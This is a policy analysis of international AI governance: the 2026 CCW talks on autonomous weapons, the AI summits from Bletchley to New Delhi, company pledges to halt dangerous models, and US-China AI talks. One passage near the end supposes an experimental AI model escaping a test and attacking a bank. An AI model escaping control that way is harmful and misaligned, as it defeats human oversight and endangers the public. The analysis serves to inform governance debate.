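*自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, summarises the text. The text describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technical components that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. It excludes systems where the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and the moment to strike. Under the text, states should keep the weapons under a responsible human command, limit their targets, duration and area of operation, and be able to deactivate them where feasible. They should also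 guard against biased data and operators' tendency to trust a machine too much. Responsibility for using a weapon cannot pass to a machine.

To reach consensus, the group had removed several provisions in its final week. Brazil objected to the loss of requirements that weapons be reliable and predictable and that their use be traceable, which it said had appeared in every earlier version. Ireland regretted the loss of references to ethics and to new legal reviews after a weapon has been modified. Norway had wanted a human to authorise any major change to a weapon's mission or targets. Austria blamed "a few delegations" that had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute.

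The governments disagreed on whether the two tiers had survived. France and Spain said they had, while Cuba listed the two-tier approach among the deletions. The most likely explanation is that the report repeats prohibitions that already apply to every weapon, such as the ban on indiscriminate attacks, but adds none for autonomous weapons. The ICRC told the same meeting that the text restated general rules without turning them into specific guidance for people who develop or use these weapons.

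In den Bosch pointed out that the report still requires users to understand a weapon's likely effects in different circumstances. That preserves part of what Brazil wanted. But the deleted words dealt more with the weapon itself, and an army can more easily claim that its officers understand a system than show that the system behaves predictably.

### Rival plans for the next mandate

The experts left the parties to decide what should happen next. By the time the review conference opened, the parties had three definite written proposals and a paper from Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore that listed options, including continuing as before.

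| Plan | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Peru's ambassador | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | A non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted mandate | An instrument of undecided nature | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The seven states were Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. They argued that governments should settle the remaining disagreements while negotiating, since another round of discussion would only go over the same points. At the September meeting, Panama had suggested that if the parties merely renewed the experts' old mandate, they should cut the experts' meetings from ten days a year to five.

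Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, was due to chair the committee handling the subject. On 23 October he circulated a draft that kept the goal of a protocol but allowed an extra year (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots wanted the one-year deadline and urged states to reject any mandate that aimed for less than a protocol, calling such a mandate a waste of resources.

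The United States argued in a paper dated 4 November that states could apply a non-binding text at once, without waiting for ratifications, and revise it as technology and military practice changed. It also said that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Under its plan, the experts would report to the next review conference, in 2031.

Britain, France and Germany avoided saying whether an instrument should be legally binding. In September, Britain asked for a mandate that could "command broad support", and Germany for work on a "meaningful instrument". France said the mandate could be to negotiate "a future instrument" but offered to accept something else if others objected. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's reporting, lists all three among the states that resisted a binding law at the conference.

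Singapore gave the best reason for caution. It also hoped for binding rules but said a treaty would hardly be effective if the states most capable of building the weapons did not join.

Meanwhile, the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough, had been voting on the subject every year. Its first resolution, adopted in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4 with the United States in favour, asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. A second, adopted a year later by 166 votes to 3, set up consultations in New York. On 29 October 2026 the Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". This time the United States voted against, along with Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. China abstained.

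The resolution also used the word "instrument", so governments that wanted a protocol and governments that wanted guidelines could both vote for it. The large majority therefore does not necessarily amount to a mandate for a treaty.

### Five days in November

The conference opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November with a dispute over procedure. According to *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026), diplomats had expected Russia to object to letting observers speak, an objection that would affect the European Union. Arete News reported that evening that a disagreement over observers' rights had disrupted the first day. Russia blocked the agenda, and the talks continued behind closed doors. The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure.

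Russia had used the same issue to force the parties into an informal meeting in 2024. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was filibustering, while the American delegates were looking for a text everyone could accept. Bot Mutiny found no Russian response in the Guardian's report.

Early in the week, a clear majority supported Schialer's proposal for a protocol by 2028. On Wednesday, Brazil's delegate reminded the other delegates that armies were already using autonomous weapons. Løvold followed what happened to the text after that.

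| Draft | Verb | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Schialer's proposal, October | Negotiate | A protocol |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate", or "consider and formulate" | A "protocol", or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | Negotiate | A protocol |
| Later that night | Negotiate | An instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, "with the presumption of a protocol" |
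| Later still | Negotiate | An instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate, by consensus | An instrument, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | Elaborate, by consensus | An instrument |

Delegates seemed unsure what a "framework protocol" was, since the CCW is itself a framework for protocols. The proposed protocol would "specify" and "codify" existing law and develop new rules only "where appropriate", so it might have required little of states even if it were binding.

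By two in the morning, those supporters had given up any assurance of a treaty but kept the word "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions. Russia then refused those as well. Løvold mentions no Russian concession in return.

The majority was in a weak position because its delegates had authority to compromise and needed a result before the conference ended. The Russian delegates reportedly had no instructions to accept negotiations and would have lost little if the talks had failed. Their lack of instructions made their refusal credible, as the bet does for the buyer in Schelling's example.

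It is less clear whether the United States would have accepted the two o'clock text. The text did not commit anyone to binding rules, so it was compatible with the American plan in that respect. If the diplomats who spoke to the Guardian were right, Washington might have let it pass, but after Russia objected there was no need to test this.

On the final day of the conference, Egypt's delegates shouted at the chair because the parties had excluded several non-member states from the negotiations. The conference ended shortly before five.

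### What the parties adopted

According to 日本時事新聞, the final document instructs the experts to produce an instrument by consensus but leaves the nature of that instrument open. The instrument should set out the principles and requirements of humanitarian law that apply to autonomous weapons, and how states can implement them. The experts are also to consider whether that law needs codifying and developing. Their report must recommend a legal form, and the document specifically raises the option of adopting the text as a binding protocol.

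The group will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027, and report to the parties in 2028. The budget for ten days of meetings is $348,700, and the convention's small support unit will gain one full-time employee. The parties also endorsed the elements from the September report.

The deadline comes from Schialer's draft, and the number of days comes from the American plan. The experts will have 20 days over two years, five fewer than the seven states wanted in 2027 alone. The American plan would have allowed 30 days before the first version was due. Two years is therefore fairly short for a group that needed 30 days of formal meetings to agree on the elements.

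The verb "elaborate" comes from the 2021 mandate, so in that respect the parties have returned to wording from five years ago. But in 2021 the experts were to elaborate "possible measures", and now they must produce a complete text. Because of that difference, governments such as Brazil and Ireland, which had refused to simply renew the old mandate, could accept the result without clearly reversing their position.

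### A step towards a treaty, or a postponement

Switzerland defended the outcome as a step forward. Tired negotiators told NPR (*Killer robots*, 2026) that it was better than nothing and showed that UN disarmament talks could still work. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate" but saw a strong signal in the number of states that favoured negotiations. Nicole van Rooijen, who directs Stop Killer Robots, said the delay put civilians at risk.

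The critics' complaint about delay is weaker than it sounds. The experts will report in the same year that Schialer wanted a draft protocol, and one year later than the seven states proposed. If they recommend a protocol and the parties adopt it in 2028, a negotiating mandate would have saved at most a year.

A mandate to negotiate doesn't guarantee an agreement either. The CCW's parties agreed in 2007 to negotiate on cluster munitions and had reached no agreement four years later. Whatever the mandate had said in 2026, Russia could still have blocked the finished protocol.

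However, the change in wording weakened the position of the treaty's supporters. Under Schialer's draft, the experts would have started from the assumption that they were writing a protocol, and a state that wanted guidelines would have had to argue for a change. Now nobody can assume a binding result, and because the experts can recommend one only by consensus, a state that prefers guidelines can block the recommendation by withholding its agreement. Without the reference to prohibitions and restrictions, a delegation can also argue that the mandate does not require the experts to discuss which weapons to ban.

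Switzerland is right that a treaty remains possible. It will become more likely only if Russia and the United States change their policies, and the mandate gives neither government much reason to do so.

### What deferral gained, and the time it took

The most valuable result of the deferral clause is probably the description of an autonomous weapon. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel have all agreed to it, and a later treaty could use it. They might have refused if agreeing to it had also meant accepting a ban on the weapons it covered. Israel's delegate made this connection explicitly in September, stressing that the report did not prejudge the nature of an agreement and that states should read it accordingly.

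The same governments are still taking part, so the CCW has far broader participation than any treaty the seven states could have concluded without them. But it has achieved very little depth. Russia joined the consensus on the September report, but in the speech welcoming the result it also said that its position on new rules had not changed.

The delay is harder to measure, because nobody knows how soon a treaty would have come otherwise. The parties to the CCW took about a year to negotiate its last protocol, on explosives left behind after wars. They adopted it in 2003, and it entered into force three years later. A protocol on autonomous weapons that followed the same course after 2028 would take effect in about 2031, 18 years after the first mandate.

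Militaries have used AI for targeting without waiting for the talks to produce an agreement. The Guardian reported that Israel and the United States had used AI targeting systems in tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran, and that the Pentagon hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day of its war with Iran. These figures are not counts of autonomous weapons as the experts describe them, because a system falls outside that description if a person chooses the specific target and the time of attack, even if software proposed the target.

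That exclusion may matter more as the technology spreads. According to media reports cited by the Guardian, the US military aims for 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour. One officer approving them all would have 3.6 seconds for each. A larger staff would have longer, but at some point human approval becomes a formality, and the agreed text does not define that point. Governments agreed on the description in 2026 partly by leaving such cases out, and military practice may already be established by the time they return to them.

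Delay also changes what governments have to give up. In 1995 the CCW's parties banned lasers designed to blind people before any army had used them, so no state had to surrender a weapon it relied on. That opportunity has largely passed for autonomous weapons. Each year of use gives more armies experience with the weapons and more companies a reason to oppose limits, which probably narrows the bargaining range for a strict treaty. But continued use could also lead to an atrocity that pushes governments toward strict limits, as Iraq's chemical attacks did.

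### Whether talks elsewhere are a credible alternative

Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people from these weapons will have to leave the CCW and pursue a treaty among willing states. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the treaties against cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, told the Guardian that governments can negotiate such a treaty in 15 months. The experts now have longer than that to prepare their recommendation.

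Support for leaving the CCW is much smaller than the votes in New York suggest. The 163 states voted for negotiations within the CCW, and Stop Killer Robots counted only 98 states open to a binding instrument. In September, 47 states joined a statement by Brazil in favour of negotiations in the CCW, and Algeria made a similar statement for the African parties, also meaning negotiations there. South Africa, which wanted a treaty mandate, warned against moving the talks elsewhere. Brazil called the convention the best path to meaningful rules and said states could not postpone that goal indefinitely.

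Some of these governments may change their minds after November. Belgium warned in October that failing to adopt a treaty mandate would damage confidence in the CCW. But supporting a protocol commits a government to little while everyone expects Russia to block it. The Guardian listed China, Iran and Ukraine among the states that expressed support or willingness for a protocol, but they probably would not all sign a strict treaty that bound neither Russia nor the United States. Governments near Russia have just left the landmine treaty for a similar reason.

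An outside process might still be useful as a threat, as Norway's rival talks on cluster munitions were in 2007. Russia faced no such threat in November 2026. If the seven states had been ready to invite others to a separate conference, the failure of the Geneva talks would have somewhat disadvantaged the states that blocked them. But the threat would have to be believable, and several of the governments needed to make it had spent the autumn saying that the CCW was the right place for the talks.

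The parties also have an option inside the convention. Panama suggested in September that they look at Article 8, which lets a majority of them call a conference on a new protocol and requires them to invite every state. Russia could not prevent such a conference from opening, and Egypt would have a seat. By custom, the conference would still need consensus to adopt a text, unless the majority was prepared to break that custom and vote. Even then, Russia and the United States could decline to join the protocol, just as they could decline to join a treaty negotiated outside the convention.

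## What was on the table at the AI summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

The AI summits have never had a written mandate like the one the autonomous weapons talks have had since 2013, so each host has chosen the agenda, the guests and the first draft. A host that didn't want to discuss a pause in AI development could leave it off the agenda. The idea of a pause was already well known, because an open letter had proposed one seven months before the first summit.

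### The letter of March 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and more than 1,000 others signed it. If the laboratories would not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

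The British government neither accepted nor rejected the proposal. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reproduces a written answer of 17 April in which Paul Scully, a technology minister, mentioned doubts about some of the signatures and pointed to the government's new white paper on regulation. He also noted that the letter was not expressly aimed at Britain or any other government, a weak point because the letter included a call for governments to step in if the laboratories did nothing. The Foreign Office gave a similar answer, also on Parallel Parliament, and made no commitment when a parliamentarian asked whether Britain would seek a six-month pause through the UN Security Council.

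Tom Tugendhat, the security minister, was blunter and came closer than any other British minister to ruling out a pause. City A.M.'s *'Genie won't go back in the bottle' on artificial intelligence* reports that he argued a halt was no more feasible than laws against maths and that Britain needed to stay ahead for its own security. But he was speaking at a cybersecurity conference in April, before the government had decided to hold a summit, so he was not setting a condition for one.

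Many people in the industry called the pause unenforceable, and the laboratories carried on. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, told Axios that the signatories were "virtue signaling" and had lost credibility with developers. By September the letter's organiser, Anthony Aguirre, was describing the British summit as the best hope for "slowing down" AI. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* calls this a subtle reframing of his original goal. The best-known advocates of a pause had therefore softened their demand before the governments met.

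### Did Bletchley exclude a pause?

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) defined its scope as two kinds of risk from frontier AI, misuse (such as help with a biological attack) and loss of human control. The organisers explicitly left misinformation, bias and job losses to other forums. Their five objectives neither included nor ruled out a pause in training. One objective was to identify measures that "individual organisations should take" to increase safety, which could have included a pause.

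Ministers' speeches suggested a narrower agenda. A week before the summit, Sunak (2023) said in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", and called this a point of principle. He wanted an international statement about the risks, an expert panel modelled on the one for climate change, and closer work with companies on testing. On the eve of the summit, Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, told an industry reception that the biggest risk was missing AI's opportunities. A government with these views was unlikely to propose a pause, although nothing its ministers said prevented others from doing so.

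Participants at Bletchley did discuss a pause. On the first day, Singapore's minister Josephine Teo chaired one of eight roundtables, on loss of control. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) reports that its participants thought current models posed no existential risk but that nobody could rule one out for future models. They suggested that governments might need greater restrictions on, or "potentially even a pause in, some aspects of frontier AI development" while safety research continued. They added that the success of such measures would depend on compliance and on stopping "bad actors" from evading them. At another roundtable, chaired by Michelle Donelan, participants disagreed about how far developers should increase AI capabilities and whether the increase was inevitable.

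No pause appears in the agreements that followed.

| Document | Date | Treatment of a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and objectives | Updated 31 October | Absent, though the organisers set other subjects aside by name |
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November | Absent |
| Roundtable summaries | 1 November | Raised as a possibility for some development |
| Statement on safety testing | 2 November | Absent |
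| Chair's summary | 2 November | Absent from the list of ideas for later summits |

In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the countries acknowledged that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop their own policies, which could differ from country to country. They also recognised the importance of "pro-innovation and proportionate" regulation. *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress* (Perrigo, 2023) reports that the government announced the Declaration at the start of the first day, so the negotiators had finished it before the roundtables could influence it. The contrast with the roundtable therefore does not show that anyone removed a pause from the text.

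The omission of a pause from the chair's summary is more revealing, because the British hosts issued the summary a day after the roundtables. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) lists eight subjects under "more ambitious policies" that participants would revisit in South Korea and France. They included turning voluntary commitments into law, involving governments in tests early in a training run, fitting an infallible off-switch to AI in critical infrastructure, and setting "gates" that would require developers to prove a model safe before deploying it. Gates could have kept a dangerous model from the public without stopping its developer from training it further. The hosts either chose to leave the pause off this list or thought that too few people had supported it.

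The second explanation fits the other evidence somewhat better. The UK government's summary of 24 pre-summit events mentions no call for a pause, though it records a request for clear government red lines on deployment. The week after the summit, a parliamentary committee asked Matt Clifford, one of the two representatives who organised it for Sunak, where agreement had been hardest. He named open-source models, how broadly to define safety, and the place of poorer countries. Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran Inflection, told reporters at Bletchley that he opposed a pause but that the industry might have to consider one within about five years.

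The published evidence suggests that the summit did not exclude a pause. Some participants raised it, no government is known to have proposed it, and the hosts left it out of everything the countries agreed to. Private drafts could still show that a government asked for a pause and was refused.

### The argument over China

The decision to invite China caused far more public argument. According to the Financial Times, the government had first described the summit as a meeting of "like-minded countries". In September two senior ministers, Oliver Dowden and James Cleverly, had to defend the change, and Dowden said the government was still working out what part China would play.

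Sunak argued that no AI strategy could be serious without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, agreed. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, he acknowledges the concerns about China's use of surveillance technology but points out that excluding China from the talks would not have slowed its work on AI. China attended the summit and signed the declaration. Donelan told Parliament afterwards that sceptics had expected it to stay away and then to refuse to sign, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023).

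China did not take part in the session on testing AI models for dangerous capabilities, which Sunak chaired on the second day at Bletchley. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants as ten countries, the European Union and the leading Western AI companies. Chinese ministers were in a parallel meeting about a scientific report on AI risks that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had agreed to lead.

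In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), Clifford denied that China had refused to join the testing agreement and said the organisers had always intended that session for like-minded governments. His reasons were that intrusive tests required countries that already cooperated on security, and that Chinese and Western AI companies did not serve each other's markets. He also thought China's existing AI rules were much stricter than any in the West.

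The organisers had thus separated a broad agreement from a more demanding one without making China choose between them. This resembles Gilligan's solution to the trade-off between depth and participation, which is to let members take on different obligations. But even the more demanding agreement required little. Governments planned to test models before and after release and to share results where it was safe. Clifford told the committee that the companies could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow".

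Sunak said at the close of the summit that "binding requirements" would probably be necessary but that speed came first, according to Bracknell News' *AI Safety Institute will make UK global hub, Rishi Sunak says*. Donelan told Parliament that a law would take about a year, while the next generation of models was due within six months. Matt Rodda of the opposition Labour party asked how a voluntary scheme would deal with a new company that declined to join, or an existing member that changed its mind.

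By late April 2024, three of the four major developers had not given Britain's new AI Safety Institute the pre-release access they had agreed to provide, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). Leaving out binding rules had saved the time needed to pass a law, but this helped little if the companies were slow to comply.

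### A conditional halt at Seoul

The second summit, in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, produced texts for three groups. On the first day, leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted a declaration that put innovation and inclusivity alongside safety and created no legal obligations. The signatories, listed in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), were exactly the governments from Sunak's testing session.

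The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU went further and agreed to develop shared thresholds for when a model's capabilities would pose "severe risks" without safeguards, for example by helping someone build a chemical or biological weapon. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* describes this as a first. The ministers set no thresholds in Seoul and only agreed to prepare proposals before the next summit. China attended but did not sign.

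The most demanding text came from companies. Sixteen signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit, and others joined later, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The original list, preserved in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), includes OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. China's government did not sign the weaker ministerial text at the same summit.

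Each company promised to publish a framework for measuring severe risks, define the level it considered intolerable and explain how it would stay below that level. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* quotes the companies' pledge to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risk below that level. Bengio welcomed this as a commitment "to halt their models".

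In effect, the companies had agreed to pause under certain conditions. The pause covered development as well as release, which went further than the gates discussed at Bletchley. Six months earlier, a pause in "some aspects" of development had been too ambitious even to list as a future topic. A pause became acceptable once the companies could decide when it applied.

| | Letter of March 2023 | Seoul commitments |
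|---|---|---|
| What triggers the halt | Nothing further; it starts at once | A severe risk that safeguards cannot keep below the threshold |
| Who must stop | Every laboratory training a system above GPT-4's level | The company whose model exceeds its threshold |
| Who decides | The laboratories, or governments if they fail to act | The company |
| When it ends | After at least six months | When safeguards bring the risk down |
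| What happens to rivals | They stop too | They may continue |

The third row weakens the promise most. The companies agreed to take advice on the thresholds from governments and others, but the law firm Freshfields notes that each company's framework would set out the risks "deemed by it" to be intolerable. A developer that wanted to avoid stopping could set a high threshold, or conclude that its safeguards were good enough.

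The last row creates an incentive to do so. A company that stops alone loses customers and researchers to its rivals, and if they build a similar model, the danger the company was trying to prevent may arise anyway. Under the 2023 letter, everyone would have stopped together. That would have removed the problem, but someone would have had to check that they had all stopped.

### How the companies have treated the promise

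Most of the sixteen companies published a framework by the February 2025 deadline. Compliance has since been mixed. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the commitments by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March without publishing details of its safety tests at the time.

Some companies have also loosened the rules they set for themselves. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework to let it adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise to stop training more capable models if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. It argued that the world could become less safe if one careful developer stopped while others continued.

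That argument is reasonable for a single company, but it also gives reason to doubt that unilateral promises to halt can last. The companies already knew in May 2024 that they had competitors. By 2026, having to stop had become more likely and more expensive, which made the promise harder to keep.

Revising a framework does not necessarily break the Seoul commitment, since each company chose its own thresholds and could change them. This also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has honoured the commitment. They would need to know what its tests found and how its managers interpreted the results. A developer that delays a model because of a safety problem may look much like one that delays it to fix bugs.

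### Paris changes the subject

Clifford had told the committee that South Korea and France accepted their roles on the understanding that they would host AI safety summits. France renamed its meeting the AI Action Summit. It took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair, and dealt mainly with investment, jobs, access to AI and its energy use. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI shortly before the summit.

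The final statement called for AI that was inclusive, open and sustainable. About 60 countries and organisations signed it, including China, India and the EU. The signatories noted the voluntary commitments made at Bletchley and Seoul but did not add to them. They set none of the shared risk thresholds that ministers in Seoul had promised to work on. No summit since has given the companies' commitments legal force, which was the first of the eight ideas that Bletchley had passed on.

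The United States and Britain did not sign. US Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, objected to foreign governments tightening rules on American technology companies, and cautioned other countries against working with authoritarian states on AI.

A British government spokesperson gave almost the opposite reason. Britain agreed with much of the statement but thought it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address the harder questions about national security. The government denied that it was following Washington. Some observers doubted this because Britain was trying to stay on good terms with a new American administration, but the stated reason was at least consistent with Britain's earlier emphasis on security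 risks.

If Britain and the United States meant what they said, no small change to the text would have satisfied both. Stronger language on security and governance might have persuaded Britain to sign but made the statement even less attractive to the United States.

### New Delhi and the next summit

India held the fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi from 16 to 21 February 2026, the first in the global south. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) describes a decisive shift from hazards to spreading AI's benefits, and India's ambition to be a counterweight to the United States and China. According to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026), many participants hoped that middle-sized powers could gain some influence over a technology dominated by companies in those two countries.

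The New Delhi Declaration was due on Friday but appeared late on Saturday. It has seven pillars, which the hosts called "chakras", and emphasises wide access to AI and respect for national sovereignty, as Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) explains. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in the declaration, only voluntary initiatives such as pooling research capacity.

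The United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi declaration, as did Britain and Russia, according to ThePrint (2026). Early reports differ on whether the endorsers were 88 countries or 86 countries and two international organisations. The second count is probably right, because ThePrint's list includes the EU and a UN agricultural fund. Others joined later, and CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) puts the total at more than 90.

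The United States signed the Declaration even though the head of its delegation had rejected global governance of AI at the summit. Nothing in the Declaration conflicted with that position, so signing it did not mean that Washington had accepted international rules. AI companies also made new voluntary commitments in New Delhi to share data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages. These commitments may be useful, but they would not require anyone to stop developing a model.

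Switzerland is due to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. Because there is still no mandate, the Swiss can return to risk thresholds, continue India's agenda or choose something else.

### More signatures, less depth

| Text | Signatories | What they undertook to do |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Cooperate on understanding frontier risks |
| Bletchley testing statement, 2023 | 10 countries, the EU and nine companies | Plan government tests of new models |
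| Seoul Declaration, 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Cooperate on safety, innovation and inclusivity |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Develop shared thresholds for severe risks |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 2024 | 16 companies at first | Halt models whose risks exceed the company's thresholds |
| Paris statement, 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations, without the United States and Britain | Support broad principles |
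| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | 88 countries and organisations at first | Support voluntary principles and initiatives |

The number of signatories roughly tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, while the texts covered frontier risks less and less. This looks like the usual trade-off between participation and depth. Clifford gave some support for that reading when he told the committee that the organisers "had to keep the declaration relatively high-level" and presented China's presence as a major gain.

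However, the trade-off cannot explain the rest of the summit series. None of the governments' texts contained binding limits, yet the United States signed at Bletchley and Seoul, refused in Paris and signed again in New Delhi. Leaving out binding limits may have been necessary to get the United States to sign, but it was not sufficient.

Much of the growth in signatories also came from inviting more countries. Britain kept the first summit, at Bletchley, to about 150 people, and all 28 countries that attended signed. India hosted representatives of more than 100 countries. Bletchley's shorter list of signatories is therefore not evidence that its text deterred governments from signing.

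Participation hardly grew when measured by the share of frontier development it covered. According to Clifford, every company that could afford to train the largest models in November 2023 was based in the United States, London or China, so the Bletchley Declaration already covered nearly all of that development. The share fell sharply in Paris, when the United States stayed out, and recovered in New Delhi.

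The change of government explains the American refusal to sign in Paris better than the content of the statement does. President Trump had taken office three weeks earlier and had already revoked his predecessor's main order on AI safety. But the same administration signed in New Delhi a year later, so the wording must have mattered too. The effect of Britain's change of government is less clear. Labour had called for binding regulation of frontier developers in opposition and won power in July 2024, but it had introduced no such law when it declined to sign in Paris.

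The hosts' priorities best explain the change of subject. France wanted investment and an alternative to American dominance, and India wanted wider access to AI. Each could leave risk thresholds out of its own draft, so neither had to bargain them away to attract signatories. Commercial competition also contributed to the change, and it was present from the start, since the British minister responsible for Bletchley had worried publicly about missing AI's opportunities. Competition probably did more to keep the agreements shallow than to determine who signed them.

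Britain did not want binding limits, which further weakens the claim that it gave them up to secure participation at Bletchley. Its government opposed early regulation on principle, so the host was itself, in Underdal's terms, among the least enthusiastic parties.

Other governments may have been willing to go a little further. Two days before the summit, President Biden had ordered companies to notify the US government when they trained potentially dangerous models and to share their safety test results. The EU was completing its AI Act, and China already had strict rules of its own. Governments might therefore have agreed in November 2023 to a modest duty to report large training runs, though almost certainly not to a pause. Still, it is easier for a government to accept a rule at home than an obligation to a rival, and a treaty would have needed the support of two-thirds of the US Senate.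 Because the summit produced no international duty to report, Trump could end the American requirement on his first day back in office without breaking an international agreement.

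## AI talks between the United States and China and at the United Nations

Any limit on frontier AI would need the consent of the United States and China, because their companies build nearly all of the most capable models. The two governments have discussed AI directly since 2024, outside the summits. Most other states now have a forum for AI talks at the United Nations, but the United States opposes that forum. Neither set of talks has a mandate to negotiate limits on AI development.

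### Geneva and Lima, 2024

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed to hold talks on AI. The Americans raised concerns about China's misuse of AI. The Chinese objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry, including export controls on advanced chips. The two sides issued no joint statement and did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

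The two presidents achieved more in Lima that November, when they affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already stated this policy with Britain and France in 2022, so the affirmation required nothing new of it, but China now endorsed the policy too.

The Lima statement covers little besides the decision to use nuclear weapons. It leaves out software that warns of an incoming attack or recommends a response, although a president with ten minutes to decide may have little else to rely on. It also does not provide for inspections, and neither military is likely to show the other its nuclear command system. Its narrow scope probably made agreement possible, since both leaders could accept it without addressing chips, conventional weapons or civilian AI.

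### The 2026 meetings

Trump and Xi agreed to start new talks on AI safety when they met in Beijing in May 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries could talk because the United States was "in the lead", according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026).

Officials held the first session in September, during a round of trade negotiations in the United States. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described the session as part of the two countries' economic and trade consultations. A dispute over tariffs could therefore disrupt the AI talks, and the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. But officials who can discuss AI, chips and tariffs together can also combine them in the kind of package Schelling described.

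Xi visited Washington a few days later. The two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and to open a communication channel for AI incidents. Their announcements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), almost match, but the White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and Beijing "in November 2026". The White House also reported that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), though Beijing still called it AI in its announcement.

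Some people have compared the incident channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis. The United States first proposed the channel as an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, but the White House has not defined what counts as an incident, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that by mid-November the governments had not said who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

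The missing definition could matter a great deal. If a Chinese company's experimental model escaped from a test and attacked an American bank, Beijing would have to decide within hours whether to warn Washington, and by doing so it would admit a loss of control and reveal what the model can do. Soviet officials faced a similar choice after the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak and chose to lie. A clear definition could not force a frightened government to give a warning, but it would make its silence harder to excuse afterwards.

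### Did the November meeting take place?

On 10 November Bessent said that Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the new dialogue, which was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He also expected the two sides to share how they test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

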